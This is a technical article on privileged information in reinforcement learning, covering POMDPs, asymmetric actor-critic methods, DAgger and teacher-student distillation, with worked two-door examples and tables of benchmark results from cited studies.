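# Privileged information in reinforcement learning: asymmetric actor-critic, teacher-student distillation and their effects on safety

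## Partial observability and privileged information

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent acts in an environment and learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Much of the training happens in simulation, and the simulator contains information that the deployed agent cannot measure. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) lists the usual examples for robots, including exact link velocities, contact forces, the pose of an object and the geometry of the terrain. Information that is available during training but not to the deployed agent is called privileged information. It can also come from sources other than a simulator, as when a language model learns from a copy of itself whose prompt contains the worked solution to a problem.

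How much privileged information helps, and whether it does harm, depends largely on whether the agent can infer it or manage without it after training. The terms for describing this come from the theory of acting under partial observability.

### Hidden states, histories and beliefs

A Markov decision process models an agent that always knows the state, meaning the full condition of its environment. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent does not know the state. A POMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, and three functions. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the expected reward for taking $a$ in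 $s$. The observation function $O(s',a,o)$ gives the probability that the agent then observes $o$, which it receives instead of $s'$.

The history $h$ is everything the agent has observed and done so far in an episode. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a deployable policy $\pi(a\mid h)$ gives the probability of each action from the history alone. During training, a designer may also run policies that read the hidden state. The goal is still to find the best policy that uses only the history, as Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) make explicit in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*.

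What a history is worth to the agent lies in the belief, the probability $b(s)$ of each hidden state given that history. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each next state, based on the old belief and the action. The factor $O$ then weights each state by how likely it makes the observation, and the denominator makes the results sum to one. Once the agent has a correctly computed belief, the rest of the history would not improve its decisions. Few trained robots or language models compute a belief explicitly. Instead, their policies use a window of recent observations or some form of memory, and have to learn whatever inference the task requires.

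Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP has no separate categories for actions that change the world and actions that gather information. A robot that stops to read a sign loses time but learns where it is, and the optimal policy accounts for both effects.

Seeing the states in training does not make partially observable problems easy in general. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) point out in *To Distill or Decide?* that learning a near-optimal deployable policy remains as hard as planning in a POMDP whose full description is known, which is computationally intractable in the worst case. Any guarantee about privileged information must therefore assume some structure in the particular problem.

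### The two doors

A very small POMDP can show most of what can go right or wrong. A hazard is behind the left or right door with equal probability. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the other gives −100, and either action ends the episode. The agent can also look, which gives a reward of −1 and reveals which door the hazard is behind.

An agent that opens a door without looking earns $(10-100)/2=-45$ on average. One that looks and then opens the safe door earns 9, and no deployable policy does better. An agent that sees the hazard from the start has no reason to look, so it opens the safe door at once and earns 10.

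However it is trained, the deployed agent must give up one point, the difference between 10 and 9, to get the information. The 54 points between 9 and −45 depend on training. Training can lose them because the agent worth 10 never looks, so an imitator has no look to copy, and because a critic that reads only the hazard's position assigns the same value whether or not the agent has looked.

The puzzle simplifies the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues, in which the agent listens for a tiger and hears it on the correct side 85% of the time. One growl raises the agent's belief that the tiger is on that side from 0.5 to 0.85, but opening the opposite door still loses 6.5 on average. A second growl from the same side raises the belief to about 0.97, and opening the opposite door then earns about 6.7 on average. In the long-run version, where the tiger moves at random after each opening,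 the agent's optimal policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) use the same payoffs, and for their worked figures they too assume that listening never errs. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) also starts from a version of the tiger problem.

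### Values, advantages and the critic

The return $G_t$ is the sum of rewards from step $t$ onward, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Three quantities follow from it:

$$V^\pi(h)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t\mid h],\qquad Q^\pi(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t\mid h,a],\qquad A^\pi(h,a)=Q^\pi(h,a)-V^\pi(h)$$

The value $V$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ after history $h$. The action value $Q$ is the same expectation with the next action fixed to $a$. The advantage $A$ is how much better $a$ is than what the policy does on average.

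Suppose an untrained agent at the two doors chooses with equal probability to open the left door, open the right door or look, but always opens the safe door after looking. Its value at the start is $(-45-45+9)/3=-27$. Looking has an advantage of 36, and opening either door has an advantage of −18.

Policy-gradient methods turn these numbers into learning. They adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

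$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_t\,g_t\Big],\qquad g_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $A_t$ is the advantage of the action taken at step $t$, and $g_t$ is the direction that makes that action more likely. Actions with positive advantage become more likely and those with negative advantage less so. Lee derives the formula for a visible state $s$, and it carries over when the history takes the state's place. It needs no derivative of the simulator or of the physics, only of the policy's own log-probabilities.

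The algorithm has no access to the true advantage, and the crudest substitute, the return from one sampled episode, is noisy. In the two-door example, opening a door blindly gives a reward of 10 half the time, and each of those episodes taken alone makes guessing look like a good idea. Subtracting a good baseline from the return reduces the noise considerably. If the baseline does not depend on the action, the average gradient stays the same, because the gradient of $\log\pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own actions. The usual baseline is a learned estimate of the value.

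That estimate is the critic, and the policy it helps to train is the actor. An actor-critic method collects a batch of episodes, computes advantage estimates from the rewards and the critic, uses them to update the actor, refits the critic to the observed returns, and repeats with new episodes. The simplest advantage estimate is $r+\gamma V(h')-V(h)$, which is the reward just received plus the critic's discounted estimate for the new history, minus its estimate for the old one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Lee describes as often the practical default in robotics, adds a clipping rule that removes the incentive for large changes to the policy in one update.

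The critic is used only during training, so a designer can let it read the hidden state while the actor reads only the history. This arrangement is called the asymmetric actor-critic.

### Behaviour cloning and DAgger

An agent can also learn without rewards, from an expert's choices. Behaviour cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to train a policy to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. The training data come from situations the expert reached, but the deployed policy faces situations that result from its own actions. A small mistake takes it to a situation that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely.

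*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how far a cloned policy's total cost can exceed the expert's. If an episode lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in situations the expert reaches, the excess can be as much as $T^2\epsilon$, and in some problems it does grow with the square of $T$. If the policy instead disagrees with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, the excess is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards. With $T=100$, $\epsilon=0.001$ and $u=1$, the two bounds are 10 and 0.1. If the expert cannot recover from a mistake, however, $u$ can be as large as $T$, at which point the two bounds are equal.

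Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), gathers data of the second kind:

1. Run the expert, record its choices, and train a first policy on them.
2. Run the current policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of these, and add the answers to the data.
4. Retrain on everything collected so far and return to step 2.

At the end, the designer keeps the policy that does best on validation. The expert may also choose some of the actions while the early policies are poor, though Ross and colleagues found that the plain version often worked best. Step 3 is laborious for a human expert but takes almost no effort when the expert is a neural network that reads the simulator's state, which partly explains DAgger's popularity in robotics.

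DAgger's guarantee still includes the error of the best policy available to the learner on the collected data. That error can be small when the expert and the learner observe the same things. But if the expert acts on a hidden state, it may take different actions after identical histories, and more rounds of data will not remove the conflict. The possible amount of conflict depends on decodability, which is how nearly the history determines the hidden state. Song and colleagues measure the shortfall in decodability as one minus the probability of the most likely state in the belief, averaged over the histories a policy encounters. In the two-door example, this shortfall is 0.5 before the agent looks and 0 afterward.

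### Distillation and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, to match the actions or output probabilities of another, the teacher. Probabilities carry more than the teacher's top choice, since they also show which alternatives it considered close. The standard measure of mismatch between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

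$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are identical, and swapping them changes its value. Forward KL uses the teacher as $P$ and averages over the teacher's actions, so it penalizes a student for giving low probability to any action the teacher takes. Reverse KL uses the student as $P$ and averages over the student's actions, so it penalizes a student for taking actions the teacher rarely takes, and the penalty grows without limit as the teacher's probability for an action goes to zero.

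If a teacher splits its probability evenly between two answers and a student puts 99% on one of them, the forward KL divergence is 1.61 nats and the reverse is only 0.64. A student trained with reverse KL can therefore concentrate on one of the teacher's answers for a modest penalty, while forward KL pushes it to cover all of them.

### Learning using privileged information

The term "privileged information" entered machine learning through classification, which involves no actions or episodes. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, proposed the idea in 2006 as "learning using hidden information". Vashist and Vapnik (2009) developed it under its present name in *A new learning paradigm*. People seem to need far fewer examples than machines do, possibly because human teachers give explanations as well as marking answers right or wrong.

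An ordinary training example is a pair $(x,y)$, an input and its label. Learning using privileged information uses triplets $(x,x^*,y)$, where $x^*$ is a teacher's extra description of the input and is missing at test time. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of predicting how a patient will be three weeks after surgery from what doctors know beforehand. For past patients, the records also show what happened during the operation and in the following days. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, describes an example in which the task is to tell blurry handwritten 5s from 8s. An independent expert wrote poetic descriptions of the digits, and the researchers turned these into 21 numerical features, including "aggressiveness" and "stability".

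The theoretical argument for privileged information is that it can speed up learning. When some rule separates the training classes perfectly, the bound on error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ examples; otherwise it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Vapnik and Izmailov illustrate the difference as 320 examples versus 100,000. They suspect that learning is slower in the second case because the learner must also estimate how badly each example violates the rule. A teacher who supplied those numbers would restore the fast rate. Real teachers cannot, so the learner has to estimate them from the privileged information $x^*$, and the gain depends on how well $x^*$ predicts them.

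In *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015) combined this line of work with distillation, which had mostly been used to compress large models into small ones. Their generalised distillation first trains a teacher to predict $y$ from $x^*$. The teacher then assigns a probability to each label on every training example, with a temperature setting that makes the probabilities less extreme. Finally, a student that sees only $x$ trains on a weighted mixture of the true labels and the teacher's probabilities. The alternative, predicting $x^*$ from $x$, can be harder than the original task. For example, writing a pathologist's report from a biopsy image is harder than deciding whether the tissue is cancerous. Lopez-Paz and colleagues expect the teacher to help most when data are scarce and $x^*$ makes the task simple, although their argument assumes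 the learning rates involved rather than deriving them.

The student's lack of privileged information can cause more problems in control than in classification. When the teacher gives different probabilities for inputs that look identical to the student, the student's best fit is their average. That is roughly the right answer for a forecast, but the average of two sensible actions can be a terrible action. An agent, unlike a classifier, can also often obtain the missing $x^*$ itself, but a teacher that already has this information never demonstrates how.

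### Where the information enters

Cai and colleagues sort practical methods for reinforcement learning with privileged information into two families, one that uses a privileged policy as a teacher and one that uses a privileged value function as a critic. Work on world models, safety and language models uses privileged information in other ways.

| Entry point | What happens in training |
|---|---|
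| Critic | The critic reads the hidden state while it scores a policy that reads only the history. |
| Teacher | A policy that reads the hidden state supplies actions or probabilities for the student to match. |
| World model | A learned model of how the environment behaves uses the hidden state as an input or as something to predict, and the policy learns with the model's help. |
| Cost or feedback | The hidden state determines a penalty or a rating, such as one based on the true distance to an obstacle. |
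| Prompt | A copy of the same language model reads a reference solution or a safety instruction, and the model learns to match that copy without the text. |

When several agents learn together, the privileged information may be the other agents' observations and actions. However privileged information enters training, the deployed policy must not use it. Lee warns robot designers against accidentally giving the student a contact label or a terrain map, because a policy that depends on either will do well in every simulated test but lack that input on the real robot.

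## Asymmetric actor-critic: a critic that sees the hidden state

Making an ordinary actor-critic program asymmetric takes little work, since it only requires giving the critic the hidden state as an additional input. But a critic that receives only the hidden state can train an agent to stop gathering information. Giving the critic the history as well keeps the policy gradient correct on average.

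### One training step

Let $\hat V(h,s)$ be a learned critic that reads the history and the hidden state. One round of training then goes like this:

1. The current policy acts in the simulator for a few episodes. It picks each action from $\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$, exactly as it would after deployment. The training program records the observations, actions and rewards, and also saves the hidden state at every step.
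2. For each recorded step, the program computes the one-step advantage estimate $\delta=r+\gamma\hat V(h',s')-\hat V(h,s)$.
3. It moves the policy's parameters in the direction $\delta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$. The hidden state affects this update only through the single number $\delta$.
4. It moves $\hat V(h,s)$ closer to the target $r+\gamma\hat V(h',s')$ and returns to step 1 with the new policy.

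After training, the designer keeps the policy and discards the critic. The policy never took the hidden state as input, so the robot needs no sensor or estimator to supply it.

For the untrained agent at the two doors, an accurate critic assigns a value of −27 before a look and 10 after one. In an episode where the agent looks and then opens the safe door, the look gets $\delta=-1+10-(-27)=36$ and the opening gets $10-10=0$, so the update makes looking more likely.

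### Robot arms and teams of agents

The method takes its name from *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017), a paper on controlling a robot arm from camera images. The actor received an image with depth information and a second image showing the goal. The critic received the positions and velocities of the robot's joints and of the block on the table, along with the goal in the same form. Because the critic's inputs were compact, it could be a plain network with three hidden layers, while the actor also needed layers for processing images.

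They built on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which the critic estimates the action value $Q(s,a)$. The actor learns by shifting its chosen action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. The critic therefore provides all of the actor's information about which actions are good, rather than just a baseline.

Pinto and colleagues trained policies purely in simulation, then tested them on a real Fetch robot arm, which had to pick up a block, push it forward, or move it to a target. The asymmetric version succeeded in all five attempts at each task. A version whose critic also worked from images failed every time. The asymmetric version also failed every time without random variation in textures, lighting and camera position. It did the same without hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever it did achieve. Five attempts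 per task is a small sample, but a difference between 15 out of 15 and 0 out of 15 is unlikely to be chance. The results show that the privileged critic was one of several components this system needed.

They also trained an expert on the full state and used DAgger to imitate it from images. In simulation, the imitator learned faster at first but levelled off at lower performance. On the real arm, it succeeded at three of five picks but never at the other two tasks.

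Multi-agent learning already gave actors and critics different inputs, as Pinto and colleagues acknowledge. Each agent in a team observes only part of the system, but the training program can access all of it. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) describes several designs of this kind. COMA, an algorithm for cooperating agents, trains one shared critic on either the system state or the joint observations of all agents. MADDPG, which also handles competing agents, gives each agent its own critic with the same kind of access. A later variant, R-MADDPG, gives the critic every agent's entire history. This pattern is usually called centralised training with decentralised execution.

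Cai and colleagues count OpenAI's 2018 work on a dexterous robot hand among the method's high-profile successes. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, add the magnetic control of fusion plasma, champion-level drone racing and a superhuman driver for the game Gran Turismo. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, include a table tennis robot that outplayed elite human players.

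### Why the hidden state alone is not enough

The critic of Pinto and colleagues takes the state and the goal as input, but none of the agent's observations. The state contains everything about the environment, but the return also depends on the agent's future actions, which depend on what it has observed. A state-only critic therefore cannot give the agent in the two-door example credit for having looked.

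Baisero and Amato prove two things about the state value $V^\pi(s)$. The first is that for a policy with memory it is generally not well defined. Computing it requires the probability of each action in state $s$, which means averaging over the histories that could have led there:

$$\Pr(a\mid s)=\sum_h \Pr(h\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

The sum includes histories of every length, which have no single probability distribution unless the time step is specified. A program can still fit a critic to data, but the critic's target shifts with the mix of early and late situations in recent episodes. Adding the time step as an input fixes the definition, though Baisero and Amato leave open whether it removes the bias.

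Their other result is that even a well-defined $V^\pi(s)$ is generally biased, meaning that its average over the belief differs from the history value $V^\pi(h)$. The proof uses two histories that produce the same belief but lead the agent to act differently. For instance, a robot in a maze may have turned left four times or right four times, and in both cases it has seen the same surroundings and ends up facing the same direction. If the policy acts differently after each, the two histories have different values, but the average of $V^\pi(s)$ over the belief is the same for both, so it must be wrong for at least one.

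The problem also affects policies without memory. In another of their examples, the state is permanently good or bad. The good state always produces the observation "good", the bad state produces "good" or "bad" at random, and the agent earns 1 whenever it chooses the action "good". The agent always repeats its latest observation as its action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the good state is worth 10 and the bad state 5. After one observation of "good", the belief is two thirds on the good state, so the average state value is 8.33, but the true value is 8.5. The average is too low because it includes the possibility that the agent has just seen "bad", when the history shows that it saw "good".

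Giving the critic the history as well solves the problem for any policy and any POMDP. The proof is one application of the law of total expectation:

$$V^\pi(h)=\mathbb{E}[G\mid h]=\sum_s b(s)\,\mathbb{E}[G\mid h,s]=\sum_s b(s)\,V^\pi(h,s)$$

The same holds for action values. For example, before the agent looks, opening the left door is worth −100 if the hazard is there and 10 if it is not. The average over the belief is −45, which is the value of that action given the history. The result carries over to the policy gradient because the policy does not take $s$ as input. For a given history and action, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$ is the same for every hidden state, so averaging $Q^\pi(h,s,a)$ times this gradient over the belief gives $Q^\pi(h,a)$ times the gradient.

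### The state-only critic at the two doors

Suppose the agent looks with probability $p$ and otherwise opens a door at random. After looking, it always opens the safe door. The hidden state is the hazard's position, and rewards are not discounted. By symmetry, a state-only critic assigns both positions the same value, $x$.

Each episode visits the hidden state once at the start and, with probability $p$, once more after a look. With one-step targets, the critic settles where its value, summed over these visits, equals the sum of the targets:

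$$(1+p)\,x=\underbrace{p\,(-1+x)}_{\text{look}}+\underbrace{(1-p)(-45)}_{\text{open at random}}+\underbrace{p\cdot 10}_{\text{open after looking}}$$

The solution is $x=54p-45$. The one-step advantage estimates at the start are therefore:

- looking: $-1+x-x=-1$
- opening at random: $-45-x=-54p$

The estimate for looking exceeds the estimate for guessing by only $54p-1$. If $p$ is below 1/54, or about 1.9%, the difference is negative and training makes looking even rarer. At $p=0.01$, the estimates are −1 for looking and −0.54 for guessing, so the agent learns to guess more often, although guessing loses it 45 points on average.

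A critic that takes both the history and the state as input assigns a value of $54p-45$ at the start and 10 after a look. Looking then gets $-1+10-(54p-45)=54-54p$, and opening gets $-54p$ as before. The difference is 54 for every $p$, which equals the difference between the true action values, 9 and −45.

The state-only critic's estimate happens to be right at the start, but it wrongly assigns the same value, $54p-45$, after the look, when the agent is about to collect 10. An agent that looks a third of the time would still learn to look, since the estimates would be −1 and −18. But few tasks let the agent get information with a single action. If reaching it takes five particular moves, and an untrained agent makes each with probability 1/4, the agent completes the sequence about one time in a thousand.

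The bias enters through the critic's estimate for the *next* state. If an algorithm instead uses the complete return and subtracts the state-only value as a baseline, the gradient is correct on average, because the policy's action, given the history, is independent of the hidden state. At the two doors, the returns of 9 and −45 differ by 54 whatever baseline the algorithm subtracts. Many practical algorithms combine the two approaches, adding up several real rewards before they use the critic's estimate. Longer sums reduce the bias but make the estimates noisier.

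Baisero and Amato also find that a state-only critic is well defined and unbiased when the policy reacts only to the current observation and observations correspond one-to-one with states. The robot tasks of Pinto and colleagues come close to this case, since each image shows the whole workspace with nothing hidden. Their success is therefore good evidence that a compact state helps when the observations are images, but weak evidence about tasks in which an agent must look for something and remember it.

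### Tests on tasks that require memory

Baisero and Amato compared critics that read the history, the state, or both on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs per method. Two of the tasks are versions of a problem called Heaven-Hell, which is essentially the two-door problem with walking added. The agent stands in a corridor with a fork, where one exit gives a reward of 1 and the other −1. It can find out which is which only by visiting a priest at the end of a third branch. Only agents trained with the critic that read both history and state learned these two tasks at all.

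| Tasks | History only | State only | History and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven-Hell (two sizes) | failed | failed | learned the task |
| Shopping (two sizes): find out where an item is, then buy it | learned | slow and suboptimal | best |
| Car-Flag: drive to a marker that shows which end of the track is good | struggled | learned | learned |
| Cleaner: cover a maze with two robots | learned | collapsed during training | level with history only |
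| Memory-Four-Rooms (two sizes): match an exit to a coloured beacon | learned | failed | level with history only |

Baisero and Amato also recorded the critics' values at the fork in Heaven-Hell. The state-only critic necessarily gave identical values whether or not the agent had visited the priest. The critic with both inputs assigned a higher value after the visit, and this difference makes the detour worth learning.

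Adding the hidden state to the critic brought no visible improvement over an ordinary history-based critic in three of the eight tasks in the table, though it did no harm either. The state-only critic hurt performance in most of them.

### What the critic gains from the state

The policy gradient needs only $V^\pi(h)$, which a critic that reads the history can in principle learn exactly, so it is not obvious why the hidden state should help. Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state works as a convenient feature of the history, and they argue against the idea that it makes the values more informative. A history-based critic must learn to turn a long sequence of observations into something like a belief before it can predict returns, and a state drawn from that belief reduces how much it has to learn. On this view, any other state sampled from the belief would serve as well as the true one.

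Unlike a random sample, the true state is related to the rewards that actually follow. Ebi and colleagues express this in terms of variance. On average, returns vary no more around their mean when we condition on the history and a privileged signal than on the history alone. Take a policy that always opens the left door. Given only the history, its return is −100 or 10, with a standard deviation of 55, so estimating the average to within about one point takes roughly 3,000 episodes. Given the hazard's position as well, the return is certain, and one episode for each position is enough. However, $V^\pi(h,s)$ fluctuates around $V^\pi(h)$ as the hidden state varies, and this variation carries over into the policy's updates. The fluctuations shrink as the agent becomes more certain of the state and vanish when the history determines it.

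Lambrechts and colleagues formally explain one benefit of an asymmetric critic. They analyze policies that act on an agent state $z$, a fixed summary of the history such as the last few observations. A summary can merge histories that lead to different beliefs, and they call this aliasing.

They illustrate the damage with another two-door problem, in which a treasure is behind the left door and a tiger is behind the right. The doors are labeled, but the rooms are dark, and whoever enters stays there forever. The treasure room gives a reward of 1 per step and the tiger room gives 0. The agent remembers only its latest observation, "left", "right" or "dark", which is all it needs to act optimally. Under a policy that always enters, with a discount factor of 0.9, the true value is 9 at the left door and 0 at the right door. But a critic that reads only $z$ assigns "dark" a value of 5, the average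 of the two rooms, and one-step learning then gives both doors a value of 4.5, even though the agent's observation distinguishes them. A critic that also reads the hidden state assigns 10 and 0 to the two rooms and therefore learns the correct value for each door.

This is because the pair $(s,z)$ determines the probabilities of what comes next, but $z$ alone does not. A critic that learns from its own next estimate therefore reaches the correct values only if it takes both $s$ and $z$ as input.

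### The finite-time bound

Lambrechts and colleagues turn this into a bound on the critic's error after $K$ updates. They adapt an existing analysis of ordinary critics, so that the two cases differ in as few places as possible. For a critic that reads only $z$, the root-mean-square error is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{td}}+\varepsilon_{\text{app}}+\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}+\varepsilon_{\text{alias}}$$

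and for a critic that reads $s$ and $z$ the last term disappears.

| Term | Source of the error | Effect of adding the state |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon_{\text{td}}$ | Finite training; shrinks in proportion to $K^{-1/4}$ | None |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ | The best critic of the chosen form still misses the true values | Same formula, but a different function to fit |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ | Training starts from one mix of situations and uses estimates from the mix $m$ steps later | Same formula, with the mix now covering states too |
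| $\varepsilon_{\text{alias}}$ | The summary $z$ merges histories with different beliefs | Disappears |

The aliasing term is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{alias}}=\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^{km}\,\big\|\hat b_{km}-b_{km}\big\|_{\text{TV}}\;\Big|\;Z_0=\cdot\,\Big]\Big\|_d$$

Here $b$ is the belief given the full history, and $\hat b$ is the belief given only $z$. The inner norm is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The outer norm averages over the situations that the policy visits, and $m$ is the number of real rewards in each training target. With a discount factor of 0.99, the coefficient in front is 200, so even a small difference between the two beliefs can make the bound large. If $z$ preserves the full belief, the term is zero for both critics, and this particular argument for using the state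 no longer applies.

Another bound limits how far the best policy found in $T$ updates falls short of the best policy that uses $z$. It includes the average critic error and a term for information lost in $z$, which also disappears when the critic reads the state. But another term can grow, because the algorithm estimates its update by fitting the critic's advantages with functions of $z$ and the action, which cannot vary with the hidden state. Before the agent looks at the two doors, the advantage of opening the left door is either 55 above or 55 below its average, depending on where the hazard is, and the fit can only give the average.

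The result rests on several assumptions:

- The critic is linear in fixed features, and the policy is a softmax of such a linear function.
- The summary $z$ follows a fixed rule and does not improve with training.
- The algorithm can draw independent samples from the situations the policy visits.
- Every policy along the way keeps some probability of reaching whatever the optimal policy reaches.

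Robots and game-playing agents usually use neural networks that learn their own summaries, so the theorem does not cover them directly. Lambrechts and colleagues argue that it still helps explain practical successes, because a recurrent network's memory is poor early in training, when aliasing should be at its worst. This is plausible, but the theorem compares two upper limits on error, and a smaller upper limit does not guarantee a smaller error in any particular task.

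### Weighting the critic by belief

A method with an unbiased gradient can still need a great many episodes to learn. Cai and colleagues show that this is true of the standard asymmetric method even in a favourable class of POMDPs, where different beliefs lead to noticeably different observations. Formally, there is a constant $\kappa>0$ such that the observation distributions that any two beliefs produce differ by at least $\kappa$ times the difference between the beliefs.

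The standard method updates the policy only at the histories it has just visited, so its total computation is roughly proportional to the number of steps it samples. Under standard hardness assumptions, no algorithm can find a near-optimal policy for this class in polynomial time, so the standard method must collect more than a polynomial number of episodes to find one.

Their remedy is to do more computation between episodes. Let $z$ be a window of the last $L$ observations and actions, and let $\hat b(z)$ be an approximate belief that the algorithm has learned. The belief-weighted update applies to every possible window, including those the agent has never encountered:

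$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid z)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid z)\,\exp\Big(\eta\sum_s \hat b(s\mid z)\,Q(z,s,a)\Big)$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the step size. The critic $Q$ still takes the hidden state as input, but the algorithm averages its values over the belief before using them to update the policy. In the two-door example, this average is −45 for opening either door without looking and 9 for looking. If the three actions start out equally likely, a single update with $\eta=0.1$ raises the probability of looking to about 99%.

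To learn the belief, the algorithm explores with policies that read the hidden state, which is allowed during training. It estimates how states change and what observations they produce, leaves out states that are almost impossible to reach, and applies Bayes' rule to the resulting model. It also adds a bonus to the critic's estimates for situations it has rarely seen, to keep exploring.

The number of episodes needed is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and observations, the episode length $H$, $1/\kappa$ and $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall from the best deployable policy. Without privileged information, known methods for this class need a quasi-polynomial number of episodes, which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. Computing time remains quasi-polynomial, and no method can do better in general, because the same limit applies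 even to planning with a known model.

The guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest, because the window must be about $\kappa^{-4}\log(SH/\epsilon)$ steps long for $S$ states and episodes of $H$ steps. With two states, two actions, two observations, $\kappa=0.5$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and 200-step episodes, that is about 130 steps, ignoring constants, which allows more than $10^{78}$ possible windows. Cai and colleagues tested the method on problems with two or three states and episodes of five or ten steps. In eight comparisons on problems where the history reveals the state, it collected more reward than the standard asymmetric method in seven, for example 7.10 against 6.41, and slightly less in one. They say scaling it up to the usual deep-learning benchmarks would take considerable engineering.

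### Choosing what to show the critic

So far the critic has received the entire hidden state, but a designer may have access to only part of it, such as an extra sensor in the laboratory. Ebi and colleagues extend the unbiasedness result to any signal $i$ whose distribution depends on the current hidden state. The proof is the same application of the law of total expectation, with $i$ in place of $s$:

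$$V^\pi(h)=\mathbb{E}_{i\mid h}\big[V^\pi(h,i)\big]$$

The signal could be one coordinate of the state, a noisy measurement, or the action that an expert with full information would take. It must not depend on the agent's next action, or the policy gradient argument fails. The proof doesn't require the return to consist of rewards, so it also covers a critic that predicts safety costs. A reference answer given to a language model's critic is also such a signal. As in the earlier proofs, the critic must still take the history as input, and the result holds only for exact values. A poorly trained critic can still push the policy in the wrong direction, whatever its inputs.

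If every such signal is admissible, a designer needs some way of choosing among them. Ebi and colleagues propose two statistical tests.

The residual test needs no trained policy. The designer collects episodes with any exploratory policy, even a random one, and trains models to predict both the return and the signal from the history and action. Subtracting these predictions from the actual values leaves residuals. If the two sets of residuals are statistically dependent, the signal contains information about the return that the history lacks. To check whether the dependence could be a coincidence, the designer compares it with the dependence measured after shuffling the return residuals between episodes. At the two doors, blindly opening the left door leaves a return residual of −55 or +55, depending on the hazard's position. The colour of the doorframe is unrelated to the return, so it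 would pass the shuffling test only by chance.

The prediction test compares two critics trained on the same episodes, one with the signal and one without, to see whether the signal reduces squared error on held-out episodes. This measures the benefit more directly but requires training both critics first.

To check the tests, Ebi and colleagues generated a random problem with 20 states, each described by five numerical features. The agent observed features 1 and 2, but the reward depended almost entirely on 4 and 5. They repeated the tests and the training ten times for each signal:

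| Signal for the critic | Residual test, mean p-value | Reduction in squared error | Total return over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 106,000 |
| Features 1, 2 (nothing new) | 0.44 | −0.014 | 107,000 |
| Features 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.07 | 0.046 | 107,000 |
| Features 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0.11 | 0.026 | 111,000 |
| Features 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.04 | 0.064 | 123,000 |
| All five | 0.04 | 0.056 | 119,000 |

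Both tests favoured the signal with the two features that mattered, and this signal also gave the best training result, 16% above no signal. It slightly outperformed the full state, but the standard deviation across runs was about 18,000, so that gap means little. The tests were less reliable in the middle of the ranking. Features 1 to 4 looked more informative than features 1, 2, 3 and 5 but improved the total return less, so a signal that better predicts returns evidently doesn't always produce a better policy.

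Ebi and colleagues then trained agents on twelve benchmark tasks, with 20 runs each. Six were navigation tasks from Baisero and Amato. In Heaven-Hell, a critic that received the agent's position and its distance from the good exit did much better than one without privileged information, but slightly worse than one with the full state. In Memory-Four-Rooms, a critic with a somewhat wider view of the agent's surroundings did better than one with the full state. The wider view also added less to the running time, 6% and 12% in the two sizes of the task, compared with 58% and 66% for the full state.

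The other six tasks come from POPGym, a collection of memory problems. These are the mean final returns:

| Task | No signal | Full state | Best partial signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole without velocities | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.58 (angular velocity) |
| Concentration | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.26 (the last two cards flipped) |
| Count Recall | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.88 (an expert's action) |
| Higher Lower | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 (the previous card) |
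| Repeat First | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.88 (counts of cards dealt) |
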